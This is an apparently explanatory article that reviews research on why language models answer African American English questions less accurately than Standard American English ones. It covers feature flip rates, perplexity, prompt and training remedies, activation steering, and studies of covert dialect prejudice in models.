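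Nobody appears to have measured how much AAE its speakers use when they type to a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 13 Black Americans about ChatGPT and other writing tools. Many interviewees said they used AAE in text messages. One gave a second-hand account of a colleague who texts in AAE but isn't comfortable using it with ChatGPT, which doesn't always recognise it.

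The participants also wrote some gossip as if texting their best friend, and ChatGPT continued it in the same "tone and vernacular". In the published example, the participant used "lil", "sus", "or sum like that" and long strings of repeated letters, but kept every "is" and "are" and didn't use "ain't" or negative concord. ChatGPT's continuation used "ain't" three times, including in "like ain't nothing happened". This is only one example, but it shows how informal writing can differ from SAE with hardly any of the grammar that benchmarks add.

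Research on voice technology gives stronger evidence of switching. For *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 AAE speakers, some of whom switched to SAE in advance to avoid being misunderstood. The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and were mostly about voice assistants. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of 30 African American users had changed how they spoke to voice technology. The researchers had selected people who blamed errors on their way of speaking, so the share among all users is probably lower.

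Cohn and Mengesha (2024) found in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* that AAE speakers talked more slowly and with less varied pitch to an imagined voice assistant than to people. The 19 participants repeated the same questions to each listener, according to AIP Publishing, so the experiment could not show whether they would also change their grammar.

Typing to a chatbot may not produce the same shift. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users wrote less formally and less grammatically to AI assistants than to human agents, so AAE speakers might use more AAE with a chatbot. But *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that ChatGPT users adapt to its style about as much as people adapt to each other. If the chatbot replies in SAE, a user who begins in AAE could drift towards SAE. Neither study looked at AAE speakers separately.

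Searching chat logs for AAE features would not settle the question, because it would miss every speaker who had switched to SAE. Researchers would need to recruit AAE speakers who agreed to share their chatbot messages and some messages to friends. They could then measure how often users switch, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

### Stress tests and everyday service

Rewritten questions that pack in more AAE features than speakers normally use can still be useful as a stress test. They can expose a weakness that would rarely appear in ordinary messages, and a model that handles five features in a sentence will probably handle one.

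Results on questions with many AAE features are harder to apply to everyday use. Suppose that each feature had an independent 1% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one. A model would then lose 7.7% of its correct answers on questions with eight features and 1% on questions with one. If benchmark questions had eight features and users' questions had one, the benchmark would overstate the loss for users almost eightfold.

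Unnatural questions can also understate a gap. Rewriting ReDial's questions with grammar rules generally lowered accuracy much less than having speakers rewrite them. Real messages may also contain slang, unusual spellings and references to earlier conversation, which grammar rules don't add. Ziems and colleagues recommend using real dialect text from the relevant setting to test any model that serves users.

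Researchers could connect the two uses by testing the same questions at several densities. With Multi-VALUE, for example, they could raise the probability of each rule in steps and plot the model's accuracy. The curve, combined with data on how often people use each feature when they write to chatbots, would give a rough estimate of the gap users face.

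## Why do models answer the rewritten questions less well?

No single cause explains the lost accuracy. Models predict AAE text less well than SAE text, and some features of AAE grammar cause more errors than others, but neither fact accounts for the size of the drop on questions that AAE speakers rewrote. Some models can solve many of the questions they miss when prompted to reason first, so the unfamiliar wording seems to change how they approach a problem more often than it prevents them from understanding it. Models also judge AAE speakers more harshly than SAE speakers, but little evidence shows that this prejudice causes wrong answers.

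### Unfamiliar text

Models learn mostly from SAE, so AAE may be less familiar to them. Lin and colleagues measured this with perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, a model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Average perplexity rose from 9.4 on ReDial's SAE questions to 17.5 on the AAE versions for Llama-3.1-70B, from 5.9 to 12.5 for Phi-3-Medium, and from 7.1 to 15.9 for Phi-3-Mini.

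To test whether unfamiliarity alone lowers accuracy, the researchers added typing errors to the SAE questions. They replaced, deleted and inserted characters and words until the questions had higher perplexity than the AAE versions. If only unfamiliarity mattered, a model should do equally badly on misspelled SAE and on AAE of the same perplexity. Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on the AAE, but Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three, did not.

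The result is strong evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain larger models' lower scores on the rewritten questions, especially since deleting words can remove facts needed to answer a question. But perplexity is an average over the whole text, so it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar words affect the answer. Random typing errors fall mostly on words that don't matter, while an AAE speaker may rephrase the one instruction on which the answer depends.

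Models may also have been trained on some of the original questions and their answers, because the source benchmarks are public. That would make the SAE scores too high, and part of the gap would have nothing to do with dialect. AAE versions would resemble the originals much less closely than misspelled copies would. Testing models on SAE paraphrases or newly written questions would show how large this effect is.

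*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also suggests that poor comprehension is only part of the problem. It found that models recognise matched SAE and dialect texts as equivalent in meaning, but performance gaps still build up at several stages, starting with tokenization, the step that splits text into the pieces a model processes.

### Individual grammatical features

Ziems and colleagues tested the effect of single features on RoBERTa, using MNLI. Each MNLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers applied one rule at a time to the hypothesis and calculated a flip rate:

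r_T = |{i in X_T : f(premise, T(hypothesis)) ≠ correct label}| / |X_T|

T is the rule, f is the model's answer, and X_T is the set of items whose hypothesis T changes and that the model answered correctly in SAE. The flip rate is the share of these correct answers that become wrong when the feature appears. The counts of new errors below follow from the published rates.

| Feature | Flip rate | New errors | Items tested |
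|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion ("Don't no suffering last forever") | 9.09% | 1 | 11 |
| Negative concord | 6.88% | 43 | 625 |
| Word swaps | 5.92% | 290 | 4,902 |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | 5.86% | 19 | 324 |
| Dropped auxiliaries | 4.20% | 62 | 1,477 |
| "Been" and "done" | 3.06% | 14 | 457 |
| Uninflected verbs | 2.88% | 44 | 1,526 |

Negative inversion has the highest error rate, but this comes from one error in 11 items, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The estimate for negative concord is much more reliable, at roughly 5% to 9%, and is clearly higher than the rate for uninflected verbs.

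RoBERTa may also have learned to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. It wrongly answered "contradiction" in 29 of the 43 new errors with negative concord. If the errors were spread evenly over the possible mistakes, only about 14 would be of this kind. In one item, the premise is that each state is different, and the AAE hypothesis is that a person can travel between two areas of a state and "not see no resemblance". A model that relied on negative words would answer "contradiction" here without analysing the grammar.

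The flip rates don't show how much of the effect is specific to AAE, because Ziems and colleagues didn't test SAE paraphrases. Almost any rewording changes some answers. If paraphrasing a hypothesis in SAE also flipped 3% of right answers, the rate for uninflected verbs would be no evidence of a dialect effect, and only about 4 percentage points of the rate for negative concord would be evidence of one. The rate for negative concord should be compared with the rate for SAE paraphrases of negative sentences, because rewording negative sentences may flip more answers in any dialect.

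The rates also leave out wrong answers that became right. Word swaps alone caused 290 new errors, enough to lower accuracy by 3 points on the 9,682 MNLI items in VALUE. But RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points with all the rules applied together. Unless the two tests used different items, many of its wrong answers must have become right.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* found different causes, with three rules explaining most of the lost accuracy in several dialects: using "it" in place of "there", dropping "is" or "are", and using "y'all". The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the number of errors a feature causes depends on how often it occurs as well as how often it causes an error when it does. In VALUE, negative concord had a higher flip rate than dropped auxiliaries but caused fewer errors, since far fewer sentences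 contained it.

### Phrasing beyond grammar

Lin and colleagues used Multi-VALUE's rules to add AAE grammar to ReDial's SAE questions at five densities, from zero to the maximum. The models generally lost more accuracy as the density rose, which is good evidence that the grammar itself causes some errors. But even at the highest density, four of the five models lost far less than they did on the questions that speakers had rewritten. Phi-3-Mini was again the exception, and lost more accuracy from the rules than from the speakers' rewrites.

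To find differences that the rules don't cover, the researchers looked for the pieces of text that best distinguish the AAE prompts from the SAE ones. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" is not a well-known feature of AAE, but it occurs in phrases such as "wrap it up", which one speaker used for "encode the final answer".

The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o lost more accuracy on questions with more of these features. The correlation was −0.318, where −1 would mean the questions with the most features always had the largest losses. The correlation was weaker, at −0.256, for a list of 12 features based on the linguistic literature, including "ain't", "finna" and "done". Lin and colleagues conclude that rules for the best-known features miss some of what affects a model.

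Both correlations could come largely from one task. GPT-4o's losses were concentrated in the planning problems, and the AAE version of the fishing problem uses "gotta" seven times, mostly in the list of which step comes first. If other planning problems also use "gotta" often, the word would correlate with GPT-4o's errors even if it caused none of them. Calculating the correlation separately for each of ReDial's seven benchmarks would show whether the features matter within a task.

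Lin and colleagues also read a selection of GPT-4o's errors, which o1-preview helped them choose. Besides misreading the instruction about naming a function, GPT-4o had trouble with comparisons such as "half as much as he be runnin'", and with double negatives and unusual word order in logic problems.

GPT-4o also used irrelevant numbers that it ignored when the question was in SAE. One problem says that a series has 8 books and 10 movies, then asks how many more movies than books "is there gon be" if you read 19 books and watched 61 movies. The answer is 2, because reading and watching don't change the size of the series. The words "gon be" place the result in the future, which may have made the "if" sound more important. The researchers don't report how common each kind of error was, so we can't tell from these examples which kind matters most.

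### Changes to the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting greatly reduced GPT-4o's gap on the planning problems, so the model probably answered too quickly without it. This explanation doesn't fit every model. On ReDial as a whole, chain-of-thought prompting widened the gap for more than half of the models, often because it helped more with the SAE questions than with the rewritten ones.

Lin and colleagues also prompted models to restate the question in SAE before answering. If a model could do this perfectly, and the AAE version had lost no information, the gap should disappear. Accuracy on the AAE questions generally improved, but it stayed below the models' accuracy on the SAE questions without this prompt. The models may have misread the AAE while restating it, or the AAE versions may have lost some information. The prompt generally improved accuracy on the SAE questions too, so part of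 the benefit probably came from processing the question twice.

Restating also tended to use more tokens, the pieces of words that companies often charge for. An AAE speaker could therefore pay more than an SAE speaker and still get less accurate answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested five other prompts on exam questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows how much simpler its explanations were for AAE questions, in Flesch Reading Ease points.

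| Prompt | SAE accuracy | AAE accuracy | Accuracy gap | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Pay attention to readability | 82.3% | 72.4% | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Several of these combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

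Telling the model to recognise the dialect raised its AAE accuracy by 3.0 points, so some errors probably came from treating AAE as faulty SAE. But the expert-teacher prompt, which concerns the subject and not the dialect, raised it by 4.1 points. That prompt also eliminated 15% of the errors on AAE questions and only 7% of those on SAE questions, which again suggests that the model was able to answer many AAE questions but needed to work more carefully. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern, and the combined prompt reduced its gap from 6.8 points to 2.9.

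A company can easily add these prompts to its product. If users had to add them, AAE speakers would need to know a trick that SAE speakers don't. The prompts about dialect and culture slightly lowered SAE accuracy. A company could avoid that by using them only for AAE, but its software would then have to guess which users speak it.

### Extra training

If models have trouble with AAE because they have seen too little of it, training on AAE should help. Training RoBERTa on both varieties did reduce its gaps in VALUE, including those on the gold set:

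| Task | Gap after SAE training | Gap after training on both |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| QNLI | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| QQP | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| MNLI | 1.5 | 0.5 |

This is good evidence that lack of exposure causes part of the gap, at least in a small model trained for one task at a time. However, most of the gold sentences came from the same program as the AAE training examples.

*DiaLLM* tested whether exposure to other dialects also helps. The researchers trained three small models on about 20 million tokens from 18 other varieties of English, such as Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, then gave them general instruction training. The table compares the models' scores before and after these two stages of training.

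| Model | GLUE / VALUE before | Gap | GLUE / VALUE after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 / 56.1 | 12.3 | 64.0 / 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 / 43.2 | 9.7 | 49.3 / 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 / 52.8 | 10.0 | 50.8 / 43.7 | 7.1 |

The gap shrank for all three models, but only Qwen improved much in AAE. Gemma's gap shrank because its SAE score fell more than its AAE score, by 12.0 points compared with 9.1.

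It is also unclear whether the dialect text caused Qwen's improvement. All three models' AAE scores fell after the first stage, then recovered during the instruction training, which had no dialect content. Testing a model given the same instruction training but no dialect text would show which stage helped.

According to *The Dialect Tax*, individual remedies reduce the disparity that a researcher measures but leave the underlying gap in place. This fits the results above, where no single change reliably closed the gap across models. The paper recommends checking each remedy at every stage of building and using a model.

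### Simpler explanations for AAE questions

Models also respond to AAE questions in a different style. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the models' explanations for these questions were simpler and had more pronouns, more positive words such as "good" and "nice", and more words about social life and the senses. Explanations for SAE questions had more words expressing certainty and fewer tentative words. The two sets of explanations did not differ significantly in length.

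The simpler style doesn't seem to cause the lower accuracy. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to pay attention to readability reduced the readability gap by two thirds, but the accuracy gap by less than a point. The expert-teacher prompt reduced the accuracy gap but barely changed the readability gap.

The style of the explanations may partly reflect the wording of the questions. An explanation often repeats phrases from the question, so an AAE question with short, informal words could produce a more readable explanation even if the model assumed nothing about who was asking. Comparing explanations for AAE questions with those for informal SAE questions would test this.

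Zhou and colleagues also report that the differences in style grew when a model answered first and explained afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the readability gap rose from 5.0 to 9.7. These figures need checking because, in the results for reasoning before answering, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same difference between AAE and SAE on all six measures, although their underlying scores differ. The paper also gives GPT-4 Turbo's readability gap as 5.0 in these results but 8.0 elsewhere.

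### A preference for SAE

Models tend to favour SAE even when a user writes in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* split tweets in two and gave six open models the first half and a choice of endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole test, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending 59.9% of the time after an AAE beginning.

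Gemma-3 seemed to be an exception, since it chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time, but in a later test on 2,000 other pairs it did so only 42.9% of the time. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so some other detail of the two tests must have differed.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each ending. Their score can be rearranged as follows, with S for an SAE ending or beginning and A for an AAE one:

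LP = average of [log P(S after S) + log P(S after A) − log P(A after S) − log P(A after A)]

A positive score means the SAE endings are more probable overall. The score was positive for every group of AAE features in every model. It was highest for sentences with syntactic features, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

Negative concord therefore stands out in both this study and VALUE, even though the two used very different models and tests. But the score also rises if an AAE ending has unusual spelling, or slang that the translation into SAE removed. Sentences with negative concord may contain more of both, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the grammar.

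One possible source of the preference is the training that makes chatbots helpful. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores draft replies so that the chatbot learns to produce higher-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for bias against AAE, and *DiaLLM* cites it as evidence that reward models steer replies towards SAE.

#### Activation steering

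The July 2026 study also tried to reduce the preference without retraining the models. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The researchers changed these numbers in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 7,000 matched tweets and averaged the difference between the AAE and SAE activations. The result is a direction in each layer that points from SAE towards AAE.
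2. They scrambled the AAE words in other tweets and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They then chose the four layers where this did most to make the AAE ending more probable.
3. While the model was in use, they added a small amount of the AAE direction to those four layers.

With this steering, models chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 18 to 24 percentage points more often, while their choices after SAE beginnings changed by less than 3 points. Ordinary retraining on matching endings gained only 6 to 12 points. In a blind comparison of 200 continuations, three AAE speakers from the research team judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%.

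Steering also made the models more likely to give the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose from 51% to 65%, although two matching labels can both be wrong. This suggests that the difference in how a model represents AAE and SAE internally affects how it interprets text as well as how it writes.

Nobody has shown that steering helps models answer AAE questions correctly. The researchers tested the steered models on MMLU and GSM8K to check for side effects, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points, but they didn't test AAE versions. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. Some AAE speakers would prefer replies in SAE, so a company would need to let them choose.

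### Covert judgments of speakers

A model can write politely about Black people and still associate AAE with bad qualities. Hofmann and colleagues found that models linked AAE speakers to negative stereotypes, matched them with less prestigious jobs, gave them harsher verdicts in invented trials, and chose the death penalty for them more often. When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the associations were much more positive. Training with human feedback, which is meant to make models more acceptable to users, could widen this difference by teaching models to hide the prejudice.

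Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the same method, matched guise probing, to housing. They took 260 of the tweets in the collection that Hofmann and colleagues had used and added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models then judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "shady", the researchers calculated:

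q = log-probability of the adjective after the dialect version − log-probability after the SAE version

On average, the models gave negative adjectives about 17% more probability after AAE than after SAE (q = 0.154), and they gave positive adjectives less. The bias was weakest for tenants and stronger for neighbours and roommates. All ten models associated AAE with negative adjectives in the roommate setting, and nine did in the neighbour setting.

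The effect of dialect is consistent but small. Abdullah and Orji compared people who like red with people who like blue to see how much the scores vary for trivial reasons, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. Some pairs of opposites also became more probable for AAE speakers, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates, which is hard to describe as a single stereotype.

The prejudice lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of what it writes won't detect it, as Abdullah explained to Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. For the same reason, the housing study doesn't show how often a model would reject a tenant.

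Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity and prejudice are linked. Average perplexity was 46 for Nigerian Standard English, 71 for SAE, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 243 for AAE, and its correlation with negative judgments was 0.923. But this figure can be reproduced from the published averages, using only one data point for each variety. With four data points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

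### Could prejudice lower accuracy?

Prejudice could cause wrong answers only if it changed how the model works on the problem, because answering a question about a train timetable or a bird population doesn't require judging the person who wrote it. For example, a model might imitate the kind of reply it associates with AAE speakers and include less reasoning.

Models' associations with AAE speakers don't explain the pattern of errors well. If those associations made answers worse in general, accuracy should fall on most tasks. Without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 47 points on ReDial's planning problems when they were rewritten in AAE, but rose slightly on grade-school mathematics. Something about the planning problems must have caused most of that loss.

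Better comprehension also doesn't remove prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found this with the larger models in their study, and Abdullah and Orji describe a similar result from 2024. Eve Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English. GPT-4 understood the texts better, but its replies contained more stereotyping.

Sentiment questions are a likely exception. If a model associates AAE with negative qualities, it may rate a favourable film review as unfavourable because of the dialect. Its errors on AAE reviews would then tend to be "negative" labels. Researchers could check this in the existing SST-2 results.

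For other tasks, researchers could put a greeting in either AAE or SAE before the same SAE question. Lower accuracy after the AAE greeting would suggest that the model was responding to the supposed speaker. They would also need an informal SAE greeting as a control, because any casual opening might affect the answer. None of the studies described here ran this test.
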